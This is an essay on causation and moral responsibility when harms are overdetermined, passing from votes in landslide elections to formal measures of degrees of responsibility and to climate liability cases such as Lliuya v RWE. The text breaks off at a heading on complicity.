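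### Which filters belong to causation?

Several filters can shorten the list of contributors. A causal filter shows that something was not part of what produced the harm, while a responsibility filter leaves it among the causes but gives us a reason not to hold it against anyone. The rule that excludes the blue shirt, the demand for a causal process and Beckers's requirement about alternatives are all causal filters. In practice, most exclusions come from responsibility filters.

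Fault is the simplest restriction. A court looks only at wrongful conduct, so it ignores the oxygen, and it ignores Gates because he had no duty to watch the switchman. It would also ignore you in the canal case. But oxygen is still a cause of fires, and so is lightning, although neither is wrongful conduct.

The person who threw the stone was reckless, so he can't be excused for lack of fault, but he could not have foreseen the flowerpot. Lawyers deal with foreseeability under the heading of *proximate cause*. Fumerton and Kress treat proximate cause, despite its name, as a moral filter that separates the people who have to pay from those who don't. The stone would have taken the same path to the flowerpot even if he had foreseen every step.

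Under New Jersey's model jury instruction, jurors consider a contribution's minimum size only after they have decided causation, although a minimum size can look more like a causal requirement. Bloomberg Law's *Putting the 'but for' Back into Concurrent Causation* describes the two steps. Jurors first decide whether the defendant's negligence was a cause of the harm. If it was, they then decide whether it was a "substantial factor", as opposed to a remote or trivial one.

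Non-superfluity is the hardest filter to classify as a condition on causation or on responsibility. Whether the quarter could be of any use depends on the price of granola bars, not on anyone's character, so we need causal facts to apply the filter. But useless money in a parking meter can still be part of the reason you don't get a ticket, even though it fails the filter. The filter tests whether you had a reason to put the money in, so it belongs with responsibility.

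If E knew what the pollutant would do and added one unit while the others were still deciding, E was at fault and could foresee the harm. E's unit also meets Nefsky's condition for not being superfluous, because the fish might still have survived for lack of pollutant. The only remaining ground for excusing E is the size of the contribution, and a jury might well call one unit out of 17 trivial. But if 17 people had each added one unit, the fish would still have died, and a rule that excused contributions of that size would excuse all of them.

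## Does a vote in a landslide help cause the result?

In a simple election all votes have the same weight, so nobody can dismiss one as more trivial than the rest. The threshold for winning is also exact. Suppose 100 people vote and 51 votes guarantee a win. One candidate beats her rival by 70 to 30. She would still have won if any 19 of her supporters had voted for him instead. Did each of the 70 help to elect her, and if so, did that give them a reason to vote?

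Many economists would say no to both. In Anthony Downs's 1957 model, voting is rational only if *pB* > *C*, where *p* is the chance that your vote decides the result, *B* is the benefit to you if your candidate wins, and *C* is the cost of voting. Since *p* is tiny in a large election, even a small cost should keep you at home. Mladenović and Vasić (2024), in *A New Solution to the Rational Voter Paradox*, describe the usual fix, which is to add other benefits, such as the satisfaction of doing one's duty or supporting one's own side. They object that if these added benefits provide most of the reason to vote, we might as well drop the calculation.

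### Goldman on partial causes

Alvin Goldman starts from causation instead in *Why Citizens Should Vote* (1999). He imagines ten friends who push a car out of a snowbank when three would have been enough. He thinks each push has some causal influence and the driver owes all ten some thanks. Goldman explains this with Mackie's idea of an INUS condition. A vote is a partial cause of a win if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set of votes. Any 51 of the 70 votes form such a set, so all 70 are partial causes. The NESS test gives the same answer for the same reason. Votes for the loser count as opposing forces.

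Goldman then assigns voters credit and blame for these causal roles. If the better candidate wins, everyone who voted for her earns some moral credit, or "quasi-moral" credit if she was merely more competent. If a bad candidate wins, his voters share the blame. This holds even if nobody learns how they voted. Since voters can earn credit even in a landslide, this reason to vote doesn't depend on the chance of breaking a tie.

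Goldman holds that voting for the winner contributes more to the win than abstaining does, which leaves open that abstaining contributes something. If a bad candidate wins, abstainers may be partly to blame, because they could have done more to defeat him by voting for a rival. Goldman compares this blame with many commentators' censure of officials who failed to speak out against the Holocaust, even if no single protest would have changed the outcome.

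In *Are Citizens Causally Responsible for Voting Outcomes?*, Nick (2021) uses the NESS test to explain how an abstention can be a cause. On this account, every non-voter is a cause of the result as long as there were enough non-voters to have changed it together. But non-voters seem to pass the test even when there were too few of them to do that. Suppose only two of 102 possible voters stayed at home, and the winner would still have won if both had voted for the loser. Just 51 of her votes and one of the abstentions together guarantee a win, because only 50 people are left who could vote against her. Without the abstention, 51 would be left, enough for a tie. So the abstention is a necessary part of a sufficient set, as the test requires.

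By the same reasoning, an abstainer deserves some credit when a good candidate wins. That is less strange given that, compared with voting for the rival, abstaining improves the winner's margin by one vote and voting for the winner improves it by two. This fits Goldman's claim that the winner's voters contribute more than abstainers.

### Tuck on the votes that did the job

Richard Tuck, a historian of political thought, makes the narrower claim in *Free Riding* (2008) that some votes elect the winner even though others would have taken their place. In the same way, a lifeguard who pulls you out of the sea has saved your life even if another lifeguard was standing by. Brennan and Sayre-McCord (2014) explain in *Voting and Causal Responsibility* that Tuck means the votes that actually completed a majority. In a British election count, one candidate's pile of ballot papers eventually reaches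 the number she needs, and Tuck thinks the papers then in the pile elected her by themselves.

A voter usually can't know whether her ballot will be in that pile, but she may want it to be, and she can estimate the chance. If 51 votes are enough to win and 70 people vote for the winner, each of their ballots has a 51/70 chance of being in the pile, or about 73%. Tuck concludes that people can have a good reason to vote exactly when their votes look unnecessary on the usual model. A vote can be part of a winning set only if enough other people vote the same way.

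His critics calculate the chance from a smaller set. The rival got only 30 votes, so 31 were enough to beat him, and the chance of being one of them is 31/70, or about 44%. Both sets are sufficient, but the set of 31 guarantees a win only together with the fact that no more than 30 people voted against her. The set of 51 guarantees it whatever the other 49 voters do. The choice matters most in a landslide:

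| Votes for the winner, out of 100 | Chance of being one of the 51 | Chance of being one of the fewest needed to beat the rival's actual total |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 100% | 98% |
| 70 | 73% | 44% |
| 90 | 57% | 12% |
| 100 | 51% | 1% |

Tuck's description of the count fits the larger set better. Nobody can declare a result after the winner's thirty-first vote, because the remaining ballots might all be for her rival.

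### All 70, or only the first 51?

Goldman and Tuck disagree about whether the first votes pre-empt the later ones, as the first arsonist's fire pre-empted the second. Goldman appeals to the rules to argue that they don't. When members of the US House of Representatives call out their votes in turn, the roll continues to the end even if the result is already clear, and officially all the votes take effect together. Ordinary elections also ignore the order of votes.

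Tuck accepts that a recount can change which votes elected the winner, since officials may pick up the ballots in a different order. It is more natural to think that counting reveals who won. All 70 ballots are in the box when the polls close, and the first 51 did not put the candidate in office before the rest were cast. Goldman therefore seems to be right about ordinary elections.

Nick admits that a voter's causal role then depends on the voting system. If officials declared a winner as soon as somebody reached 51 votes, the winner's last nineteen supporters would not have helped cause the win. Nick thinks we could still blame them for backing a bad candidate, because they couldn't be certain that their votes would come too late.

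On Nefsky's account, whether a vote helps depends partly on what was still possible when it was cast. In a secret ballot, the candidate might still lose for lack of votes while people are voting, even if polls predict a landslide. All 70 votes could therefore help, and they do help if all 70 are also causes. In a public roll call, the outcome is settled once 51 members have said yes and can't change their votes. The other 19 are then like the altruist who arrives with a pint when the cart is full, so Nefsky's account implies, as Tuck holds, that only the first 51 helped. Under the NESS test, all 70 are still causes if the votes take effect together at the end.

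### What is a surplus vote worth?

*Valuing Unnecessary Causal Contributions* (2015), a post on a philosophy blog, grants Goldman's causal claim but doubts that being a cause has any moral significance.

Brennan and Sayre-McCord offer two cases that support this doubt. In the first, everyone expects the better candidate to get 60% of the vote, and one of her supporters could do the community a modest service by being out of town on election day. It seems clear that he should go, even if her victory matters far more than the service.

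In the second, seven coastguards receive two distress calls. A ship with 140 people on board needs a rescue boat with a crew of six, and one person can take a small boat to save somebody else. If all seven go to the ship, Goldman's view makes each of them a partial cause of saving 140 people. On Tuck's view, each has a six-in-seven chance of being in the set that saved the 140. Even if they split the credit equally, each would get more than by saving one person alone. But one of them should take the small boat, because then all 141 people live.

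Tuck acknowledges that being the only person able to do something can be a good reason to do it, and Brennan and Sayre-McCord allow that they may disagree with him more about emphasis than about principle. Still, Tuck's reason has to outweigh the appeal of a share in saving 140 people, and it is hard to see why it would unless what matters is how many lives depend on the choice.

Nick points out that surplus votes do increase the winner's margin. A candidate who wins by 70 to 30 can claim a stronger mandate than one who wins by 51 to 49. But no politician governs differently because she got 70 votes instead of 69, so the same puzzle arises about whether a single surplus vote helps cause the stronger mandate.

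Wanting to be a cause can also look self-regarding. Brennan and Sayre-McCord compare it to a new dean's wish to leave her mark on a university, whether or not her changes improve it. Somebody with that ambition should vote for whoever is going to win, since nobody can help cause a victory that doesn't happen. Goldman can reply that only a vote for the better candidate earns credit. An interest in possible winners may even be an advantage. Ridge (2021), in *Voting for Less than the Best*, argues that an account close to Goldman's offers the best hope of explaining why people shouldn't throw their votes away on candidates who have no chance. (Ridge thinks Goldman's own view of causation is flawed but that Carolina Sartorio has shown how to amend it.)

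Jason Brennan (2009), in *Tuck on the Rationality of Voting*, asks what the argument offers two kinds of voter. The first wants the good candidate to win and also wants to be a cause of her victory. If being a cause is worth $50 to him and staying home to watch the *Godfather* films is worth $40, he should vote only if his chance of belonging to the winning set is above 80%, so 73% isn't enough. The second voter only wants her to win. Given how everyone else is voting, she will win whether or not he votes, and if he abstains he can also watch television.

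This argument is about when it is rational to vote, but it also raises a problem for a duty to vote. If the duty is based on the good that the candidate will do in office, it is unclear why it should require a vote on which none of that good depends. Goldman's reason is a moral one, so it applies even to someone who has no wish to be a cause. But he still has to explain why people should seek credit for a contribution that nobody needed.

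Mladenović and Vasić try to strengthen his account with Condorcet's jury theorem. If voters choose independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a larger group is more likely to have a correct majority. The theorem may reassure a voter that the result he helps to cause is the better one, but it doesn't show why he should add his vote. Adding two voters makes the majority more reliable only because those two sometimes change the result.

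Goldman's view is more persuasive when the result is terrible. Someone who voted for Hitler in July 1932 can't excuse himself by saying that his vote made no difference. Brennan and Sayre-McCord agree, but mainly because of what he did regardless of the outcome. He held an odious view, expressed it by voting and put his own agency behind a bad cause. The same criticism applies to people who vote for a monstrous candidate who loses, although Goldman couldn't hold them responsible for a victory. Brennan and Sayre-McCord are also inclined to hold the winner's supporters responsible for the result whether or not their votes helped cause it, in which case the causal test would matter little.

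They also question Goldman's suggestion that people vote because they understand that they are partial causes of the result. A voter who feels more responsible for the result may worry more about choosing the wrong candidate, and so stay at home.

### The proportionality requirement

Nye and colleagues turn this kind of doubt into a general test for theories of collective action. According to their *proportionality requirement*, other things being equal, the strength of your reason to contribute to a collective effort is proportional to your contribution's expected benefits (the benefits it might bring about, weighted by their probability). If a good candidate for governor is far ahead and has plenty of volunteers, you should help a good candidate in a close local race instead, even though the governor could do more good.

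In their clearest example, two people have been poisoned. The hardier victim needs one dart of antidote to survive, and the more vulnerable one needs two. Other rescuers have just fired one dart at each, and you have the last dart. It is all the antidote the hardier victim needs but only half of what the other needs, so on one way of measuring causes, it would contribute more to saving the hardier victim. But you should obviously fire at the vulnerable one, who will die without it.

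The requirement also raises a problem for Goldman in US presidential elections, where a candidate usually gets all of a state's electoral votes or none. A vote for the winning candidate belongs to a sufficient set only if she carried the voter's state. Her supporters in a state she is sure to win therefore have a good chance of being among the causes, and those in a state she is sure to lose have almost none. Yet a supporter in either state may have the same tiny chance of changing the result.

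A theory can meet the requirement while recognizing reasons to contribute other than expected benefits, such as fairness, virtue or helping, as long as these reasons become stronger and weaker in proportion to the expected benefits. Goldman suggests in a note that we could count being a partial cause of a good result as one of the outcomes of voting, which would make his approach a special case of the economists' model. But this doesn't meet the requirement, because being a partial cause is supposed to be valuable even if the candidate doesn't need the vote.

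If everyone could be nearly certain beforehand of a result close to 70 to 30, this requirement would give each supporter very little reason to vote. Nye and colleagues allow that when we instead judge people afterwards, we may be torn between asking how much depended on an act and asking how much it did to produce the outcome. So Goldman could be right that all 70 voters elected the candidate, but wrong that this gave them much reason to vote.

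### Outcomes that nobody votes on

The argument for counting all 70 votes as causes also applies outside elections, and the coastguard example shows that the gap between being a cause and having a reason to join in exists there too.

Other parts of the argument are harder to apply to other cases. Tuck can calculate a voter's chance of being in the winning set because everyone knows how many votes are enough to win. Nobody knows how much exhaust is enough to cause a particular climate harm, and the Harmless Torturers' victims may have no exact threshold. The argument also relies on votes counting equally. Any of the 70 voters can replace any other in a set of 51, so they all pass the NESS test, whereas the smallest polluter of the lake could pass or fail depending on how much the others had added.

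An election also has a closing date, and nobody takes office before it, so every valid vote arrives in time to count. Pollutant, however, can reach the lake after the fish are dead. If people can go on contributing indefinitely, there is never a day when anyone can count all the contributions and say who the 70 were.

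## Can responsibility for an overdetermined harm be divided into shares?

When 70 people with equal votes elect a candidate, they have equal claims to have elected her, but contributions to a harm are often unequal. In the polluted lake, where 10 units kill the fish, A added 6 units, B and C added 4 each, and D added 2. All four pass the NESS test, but because its result is only a yes or no, we can't use it to decide whether A should answer for more of the damage than D, or how much more. We would need to derive a number from the test, and there are several ways to do that.

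### How close was the act to being decisive?

In *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern measure an act's responsibility for an outcome by how much else would have had to change before the outcome depended on that act. If *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed, the act's *degree of responsibility* is 1/(*k* + 1). An act that isn't a cause has degree 0. When a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, the outcome already depends on each vote for her, so each of her voters has degree 1. When she wins by 11 to 0, five other people would have to switch sides first, so each of her voters has degree 1/6. In the 70 to 30 election, each of the winner's voters has degree 1/20.

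In the lake example, each of the four has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. None of them was decisive, but each would have been if the right one of the others had stayed away, so *k* is 1 for all of them.

This measure is closely related to the security of an outcome. The more people would have to withdraw to prevent a harm, the lower each contributor's degree of responsibility. That makes "responsibility" a doubtful name for it. Suppose it takes 900 turns of the switch to cause severe pain. If exactly 900 torturers take part, each has degree 1. If they recruit another hundred, each has degree 1/101, though the original 900 act just as before. It is hard to believe that recruiting more torturers makes the original ones less responsible. Chockler and Halpern say that "degree of criticality" might have been a better term.

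They define *degree of blame* separately, as the degree of responsibility an agent should expect her act to have, given her beliefs before she acts. Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, knowing that only one rifle has live bullets but not which. The man with that rifle has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have degree of blame 1/10. In the lake case, suppose D is sure that B and C will pollute and thinks there is an even chance that A will. D's degree of responsibility is 1/2 if A pollutes and 1 if A doesn't, because D's units are then decisive. D's degree of blame is the average, 3/4. The definition can also use the beliefs that D should have had, which a lawyer might prefer. It leaves out intentions and the alternatives open to the agent, so it is at most one part of moral blame.

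The measure also doesn't take into account the size of each contribution. In another of their examples, one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch and another dumps 100. The porch can bear only 999 pounds, so it collapses. Chockler and Halpern are somewhat inclined to hold the first person more responsible, and they suggest weighting each change by its size. We divide the act's weight by the sum of that weight and the weight of the lightest set of other changes that would make the act decisive. In the lake example, this gives A 3/4, B and C 1/2 each, and D 1/4.

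Surprisingly, it doesn't help with the porch. The porch would have held without either load, so both loads are already decisive and both people have degree 1, with or without weights. (The paper gives each of them 1/2 before weighting, which seems to be a slip.)

### Counting the sets that need the act

In *Degrees of Causation* (2009), Braham and van Hees start from the NESS test. They agree that within any one sufficient set, an act either is a cause or isn't. In the set {B, C, D}, for example, D's 2 units were just as necessary as B's 4. But one act may be necessary to more sufficient sets than another, and we can count those sets.

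The obvious sets to count are the minimal sufficient ones. The lake case has three. A, B and C each belong to two of them and D belongs to one, which makes seven memberships in total. A, B and C therefore each get a 2/7 share of the responsibility, and D gets 1/7.

Braham and van Hees reject this method because of how it divides shares in a five-member committee. A proposal passes if the first member votes for it, or if at least three of the other four do. All five vote for it. The first member's vote is sufficient by itself, so it belongs to only one minimal sufficient set, while each of the other votes belongs to three. The first member therefore gets a share of 1/13 and the others get 3/13 each, although only the first could have passed the proposal alone.

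Their solution is to count every sufficient set that would stop being sufficient without the act, even if the set also contains somebody it doesn't need. On the committee, the first member now gets 11/23 and the others get 3/23 each. In the lake, A is needed in {A, B}, {A, C}, {A, B, C}, {A, B, D} and {A, C, D}. B and C are each needed in three sets, and D is needed only in {B, C, D}, so the shares are 5/12, 3/12, 3/12 and 1/12. Including idle members doesn't inflate the shares in general, though it may seem odd that D's idle presence in {A, B, D} raises A's count. A bystander who did nothing to the lake could be added to any set, which would double everyone's count and leave the shares unchanged.

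The *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for dividing what a group achieves together, uses orderings instead of sets. We imagine the four people adding their pollutant one after another, and pick out whoever brings the total to 10. Of the 24 possible orders, this is A in 10, B and C in 6 each, and D in 2. These are the same shares as before, but only because the second or third person always completes the total, and both positions have equal weight. On the committee, the Shapley value gives the first member 3/5 and the others 1/10 each.

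Chockler and Halpern's measure gives a vote in a 1–0 win and a vote in a 100–99 win the same degree of responsibility, 1. They mention plans for a measure based on the Shapley value, which could distinguish the two. Braham and van Hees are wary of the Shapley value because one of the principles Shapley used to derive it requires a person's value in two combined situations to equal the sum of her values in each. They see no reason to expect causes to meet this requirement, since combining two situations can create causal relations that neither contained.

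### Splitting contributions again

Braham and van Hees treat quantities of a single substance differently. They split the contributions into equal lots of the largest size that divides every contribution and the threshold exactly. In the lake example, a lot is 2 units, so there are eight lots, any five of which are fatal. The lots are interchangeable, so each gets a 1/8 share. A, B, C and D therefore get 6/16, 4/16, 4/16 and 2/16, which are also their shares of the pollutant.

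| Measure | A (6 units) | B and C (4 units each) | D (2 units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to being decisive | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Minimal sufficient sets | 2/7 (29%) | 2/7 (29%) | 1/7 (14%) |
| All sufficient sets that need the act | 5/12 (42%) | 3/12 (25%) | 1/12 (8%) |
| Shapley value | 10/24 (42%) | 6/24 (25%) | 2/24 (8%) |
| Share of the pollutant | 6/16 (38%) | 4/16 (25%) | 2/16 (13%) |

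There is a good reason to count each toxin a firm dumps as a separate act. Suppose three firms each dump a different toxin into a river, and any one of the toxins would kill the fish. Each firm gets 1/3 of the responsibility. If the first firm buys the third and dumps both toxins itself, its share should rise to 2/3. But if we count everything a firm dumps as one act, the two remaining firms get 1/2 each, so the second firm's share rises from 1/3 to 1/2 even though it did nothing new.

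The drawback of splitting a single substance this way is that the threshold no longer affects anyone's share. Suppose one firm dumps 2 litres of a toxin and another dumps half a litre, and 1 litre is enough to kill the fish. The second firm gets a 1/5 share, although its half litre is necessary to a sufficient set only if we split what the first firm dumped. Similarly, E, who added 1 unit to the lake, goes from no share to 1/17.

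Raising the threshold shows most clearly that these methods measure different things. If it had taken all 16 units to kill the fish, everyone would have been necessary. Chockler and Halpern's measure would then give each person 1, and both ways of counting sets, like the Shapley value, would give each person 1/4 if we didn't split anything. But A's share of the pollutant would still be three times D's. You might think D is now as responsible as A, because D too could have saved the fish by staying away, or that A is still worse, because A added more. The choice depends on whether you care about necessity or amount, and more arithmetic can't settle it.

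### Does causation itself come in degrees?

Perhaps we could choose a measure by finding out what degrees of causation are. According to Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, the legal philosopher Michael Moore thinks causation comes in degrees, and the law only has to decide what degree is enough for liability. On his view, a cause closer in time to the harm is generally more of a cause. Alex Kaiserman denies that one thing can be more of a cause than another, but thinks it can contribute more. If Alice and Bob surround a tree together, neither surrounds it more than the other, but Alice may do more of the surrounding. Sara Bernstein argues that we need a theory of degrees of contribution to explain how causation bears on moral responsibility.

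Sartorio argues in *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees* that causal contributions have no degrees. Suppose you cook a dish with black beans and cilantro. Any beans would have done, but no other herb would. The beans come closer to being sufficient for the dish, and the cilantro comes closer to being necessary. Both seem to be good ways of measuring a contribution, and Sartorio sees no principled way to choose between them. She concludes that it makes no sense to ask which ingredient contributed more, all things considered. In the ethics of war, some philosophers hold that civilians are not liable to attack because they contribute so little to the fighting. If Sartorio is right, civilians' protection must have some other basis.

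The lake is a better case for degrees than the dish. A came closest to doing enough alone, and A's absence would also have brought the total closest to a safe level. None of the five measures ranks D above A. The conflict is serious when people contribute different kinds of thing, as they may when writing a paper together. Baron and colleagues imagine a paper for which one person had the idea without which it might not exist, another put in most of the hours doing work that anyone could have done, and a third wrote most of the words. They think that once we know all this, we gain nothing by asking who did the most to cause the paper.

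They recommend explaining differences in culpability without appealing to degrees of causation. Whatever makes one act more of a cause than another, such as a greater degree of necessity, can explain directly why one person is more culpable. Often we need only ask how much harm each person caused, as with the pollution of a lake, which comes in degrees. But A and D caused the death of the fish together, so there we would have to fall back on necessity, the amount each added, or some other feature.

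They also have a mathematical argument. Suppose we rank three or more causes separately by necessity, by sufficiency and so on, and look for a rule that combines these into a single overall ranking. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule can satisfy all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible pattern of separate rankings.
- A cause that is ahead on every separate ranking is ahead overall.
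- How two causes compare overall depends only on how those two compare on each separate ranking.
- No single ranking always decides the result.

Baron and colleagues conclude that some causes can't be ranked against each other, so degrees of causation can't be used to allocate responsibility. But Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only the order of the causes. The measures for the lake are numerical, so we could average them, although we would have to defend the weight we gave to each. Baron and colleagues also have to explain why their argument doesn't rule out degrees of responsibility. They reply that we don't usually combine legal, moral and other kinds of responsibility into one, but that doesn't help a judge who has to weigh necessity against quantity within one kind.

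Other philosophers defend the view that causation comes in degrees. Demirtas (2022), in *Causation comes in degrees*, points to everyday questions such as which of two factories contributed more to a river's pollution. Goh (2023), in *It's Difficult to Explain Away the Appearance That Causation Comes in Degrees*, replies to Sartorio. Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg (2026), in *Degrees of Token Causality*, think degrees can be useful even if we have several conflicting ways to measure them. One map of the causes of obesity has 108 factors, and a scientist who learns only that all of them are causes doesn't know where to start. But Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg agree with Sartorio that degrees of causation can't settle degrees of moral responsibility. So even if causation comes in degrees, we would still have to decide which measure is relevant to blame.

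### Must the shares add up to one?

All these measures except Chockler and Halpern's divide a whole into parts. If blame divided this way, a murderer could halve his blame by finding an accomplice. Braham and van Hees design their causal shares to add up to one, but they allow that a person with a small share may bear full responsibility for the outcome. This fits Parfit's rescue, in which each of four people saves the same hundred lives with the others' help.

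They also think people with equal causal shares can differ in responsibility. Suppose a junior officer orders soldiers to execute a prisoner, and a senior officer who could have countermanded the order stays silent. Their measure gives the two officers equal causal shares, but they consider the senior officer more responsible because he had more authority.

Even someone with no share may be blameworthy. Suppose a harmful proposal needs 51 points to pass, and the three people who vote for it have 35, 20 and 15 points. The first two have enough together, and the third person's vote isn't a necessary part of any sufficient set. But this is a matter of luck, because the third person's vote would have been a cause if another person with 15 points had also voted in favour. Braham and van Hees suggest that blame may require only that an act could have been a cause in this way. We can say the same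 about D in the version of the lake case where B and C add 5 units each and D fails the NESS test.

Unlike blame, the cost of repairing a harm has to be divided into shares that add up to the total. If each of the four polluters paid the full value of the fish, the owner would be paid four times over.

### Dividing the bill

Courts have two main ways to prevent that. Under *joint and several liability*, the owner can recover the whole loss from any one polluter, but can't recover it twice. Under *proportionate liability*, each polluter pays only a share.

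Suppose the fish were worth $16,000 and A is now bankrupt. Under joint and several liability, the owner can collect all the money from D, who may then be able to recover something from B and C. Under proportionate liability by quantity, D owes $2,000, and the owner never gets the $6,000 that A should have paid. The choice between these rules determines who bears the risk that a polluter can't pay. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that joint and several liability fits poorly with their measure, citing the American principle that another wrongdoer's part in an injury doesn't reduce a defendant's responsibility for it.

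A court that divides damages also has to decide what the shares should reflect. Baron and colleagues imagine a company that goes bankrupt after one director loses a million dollars through mild negligence and another loses a hundred thousand through gross negligence. If shares follow the amount lost, the first director should pay ten times as much as the second, but if they follow fault, the second may well owe more. Wright's *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes* (2021) treats causation, legal responsibility and final liability as separate issues, so passing the NESS test doesn't determine how much anyone owes. In *Paroline*, the US Supreme Court adopted no formula for measuring the defendant's relative role.

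Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer, asked a German court to assign responsibility by share of emissions. He feared that a glacial lake above his town would flood his house as the climate warmed, and he sued the energy company RWE for part of the cost of lowering the water. *Hamm Higher Regional Court dismisses Lliuya v RWE climate action*, by the law firm CMS, puts that cost at about €3.5 million. Lliuya claimed that RWE had produced 0.47% of all carbon dioxide emissions since industrialisation, a figure later reduced to 0.38%. RWE's share of the cost would therefore be about €16,000 or €13,000. At the lower figure, he would have to win against more than 250 emitters of RWE's size to recover the full cost.

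The Regional Court of Essen dismissed the claim against RWE in 2016. According to the law firm Ashurst, the court reasoned that the flood risk would remain without RWE's emissions, that all emissions mix indistinguishably, and that even a major emitter adds too little to matter. This reasoning applies the but-for test to the risk as a whole.

In May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm also rejected the claim on appeal, but for a different reason. Paul Hastings reports in *RWE case establishes legal precedent for corporate climate accountability worldwide* that the court put the chance of a flood reaching the house within 30 years at only 1%. Baker McKenzie's *Germany milestone decision gives a tailwind to climate lawsuits against companies* (2025) explains that because the danger was not great enough, the court didn't have to decide whether or how much RWE's emissions had contributed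 to the melting of the glacier.

The judges still discussed causation, in remarks that don't bind other courts. RWE had argued that even 0.38% was too little to affect the risk meaningfully. According to Verfassungsblog (2025), a German blog on constitutional law, the court replied that every emission contributes to climate risks and that the alleged flood risk would be slightly lower without RWE's emissions. The court therefore did not need the NESS test. Because it treated risk as a matter of degree, it could say that RWE made a difference to the risk, even though the risk would still have existed without RWE.

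The court also said that a polluter might have to bear costs "in proportion to their share of the emissions", as quoted by Boxel-Woolf (2025) of the news agency AFP. Dividing costs this way suits a harm with no known threshold, because it doesn't require us to know how much is enough to cause the harm, as counting sufficient sets does. But a firm's share of emissions is its share of the risk only if each tonne adds about the same amount of risk. Paul Hastings quotes the court's remark that a defendant's quota is "constantly changing" and would have to be adjusted. If a firm stopped emitting, its share of all emissions to date would fall as others kept emitting.

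In a July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice concluded that an injured state can invoke the responsibility of a single state that has breached its obligations, even though many others have contributed to climate change. The judges thought it scientifically possible to work out each state's total contribution to global emissions. But they left causation to be established case by case and gave no formula for dividing reparations.

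On this view, a state is responsible only if it has acted unlawfully. The Hamm court's remarks go further. Morgan Lewis' *A German Court Goes Green* (2025) reports that a small but not negligible contribution could make an emitter liable even if its emissions were lawful. A company could then owe its share of the cost without having done anything wrong, much as Kutz thinks the friend who went to fetch the drinks owes the gardener something for the ruined flower bed.

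## Does contributing matter morally when the harm would have happened anyway?

A company can owe part of the cost of a harm without having done anything wrong, so knowing who should pay afterwards doesn't settle what anyone should do beforehand. George the chemist must decide whether to take a weapons job that another scientist will take if he refuses. Nefsky also considers a gunman who knows someone else is about to shoot a man dead. If the gunman fires at the same moment, the victim will suffer no more than he would have anyway. Many people think both George and the gunman have a reason to refrain, even though refraining wouldn't prevent the harm in either case.

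### Open and closed cases

Nefsky thinks philosophers often treat two different problems as one. In an *open case*, the outcome still depends on what people do, and the problem is to explain why each of them should help to avoid a harm when one person's act seems to make no difference. In a *closed case*, the outcome is already settled, and the problem is to explain why anyone should still avoid being among its causes.

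Nefsky separates the problems with two pairs of cases. In Drops of Water, the men's relief depends on how many altruists pour water into the cart. In Certain Water, a perfectly reliable machine will fill the cart anyway. The second pair contrasts the actual climate, where some serious harm is now inevitable but a great deal still depends on future emissions, with an imaginary climate that has passed a tipping point, after which things will be as bad as they could be whatever anyone emits.

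The reason not to drive a gas-guzzling car is surely stronger in the actual climate than in the doomed one, where the harm is certain. But if the reason is only that driving makes you part of the group that causes the harm, or that refraining expresses concern, it should be equally strong in both. Wieland's revised view does worse, because it makes the reason strongest in the doomed climate. Under Nefsky's own condition, that the harm might still not occur because too few people act that way, the driver has a reason only in the actual climate.

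The closed cases don't all seem alike. Nefsky has no clear intuition that anyone should pour in Certain Water or stop driving in the doomed-climate case, though she allows that people who think so may be right. Her intuition is clearer about the last of the Harmless Torturers. A good account of closed cases should explain why the reason to refrain seems strong for the gunman and weak or absent for the driver.

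### A duty not to do harm

We may have a duty not to harm people that doesn't depend on what would have happened otherwise. Unruh (2020), in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, argues that an act can count as harming either by making a difference to a harm or by causally contributing to one, and that there is a reason not to do it in either case.

Asking only whether an act made someone worse off may miss some harms. Suppose a government adopts a wasteful policy that leaves people in the distant future badly off. The policy also affects who has children and when, so those people would never have existed without it. It hasn't made them worse off than they would have been, but it still seems to have harmed them.

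Unruh describes contributing to a harm as an intrusion into the victim's proper sphere. This fits the gunman well, because his bullet enters the victim's body, and that is just as much an intrusion when a second bullet arrives at the same moment. The description fits George less well, because nobody gets hurt unless other people decide to make and use the weapon.

Budolfson, in *The Inefficacy Objection to Deontology*, argues that the ordinary prohibition on harming doesn't cover people who buy factory-farmed meat. Shoppers in Australia and New Zealand buy meat much as Americans do, he says, but farm animals there generally receive better treatment. He concludes that American farm animals suffer mainly because of what producers and governments do, not what shoppers do. George is more like a producer than a shopper, since he helps make the thing that does the damage. So the prohibition may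 apply to him, but less clearly than to the gunman.

Unruh tentatively treats the reason against contributing to a harm as no weaker than the reason against making a difference to one, which raises a difficulty. In Nefsky's version of George's case, refusing might make things slightly worse, because the rival lacks George's scruples, while accepting would contribute to all the harm the weapons do. If both reasons are equally strong for the same amount of harm, it seems that George should refuse, even though the potential victims would be safer if he accepted.

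Torpman (2024), in *Responsibility-Based Reasons to Act in Collective Impact Cases*, defends a similar duty and uses the NESS test to determine what counts as contributing. On his view, people have a responsibility not to contribute to harm "where avoidable". This responsibility is *prospective*, meaning that it concerns what they will do. Whether it applies in a closed case depends on whether the harm or the contribution has to be avoidable, because the gunman can avoid contributing to the man's death but can't avoid the death itself.

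One of Torpman's examples suggests that avoiding the contribution is what matters. A construction worker will fall from a wobbly scaffold unless you and four other bystanders all hold it steady, and you know that the other four won't. Staying where you are guarantees the fall, so it passes the NESS test. Torpman concludes that you have a reason to step in, though he thinks the danger and lost time outweigh that reason. But even if stepping in were safe and took no time, it is hard to see the point of holding a scaffold that will come down anyway. And if this reason applies to you as well as to the gunman, it doesn't explain why his case seems so much clearer.

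As Torpman reports, Ewan Kingston and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong deny that the driver contributes to climate harm at all. They think dangerous warming emerges from greenhouse gases in the way that sliminess emerges in a quart of oil, though no molecule in it is even slightly slimy. Torpman replies that no single vote has a winning quality either, but a vote can still belong to the set that elects a candidate. That seems right, so the driver in the doomed climate may be as much a contributor as the gunman, and something other than contribution must explain the difference between them.

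### Complicity

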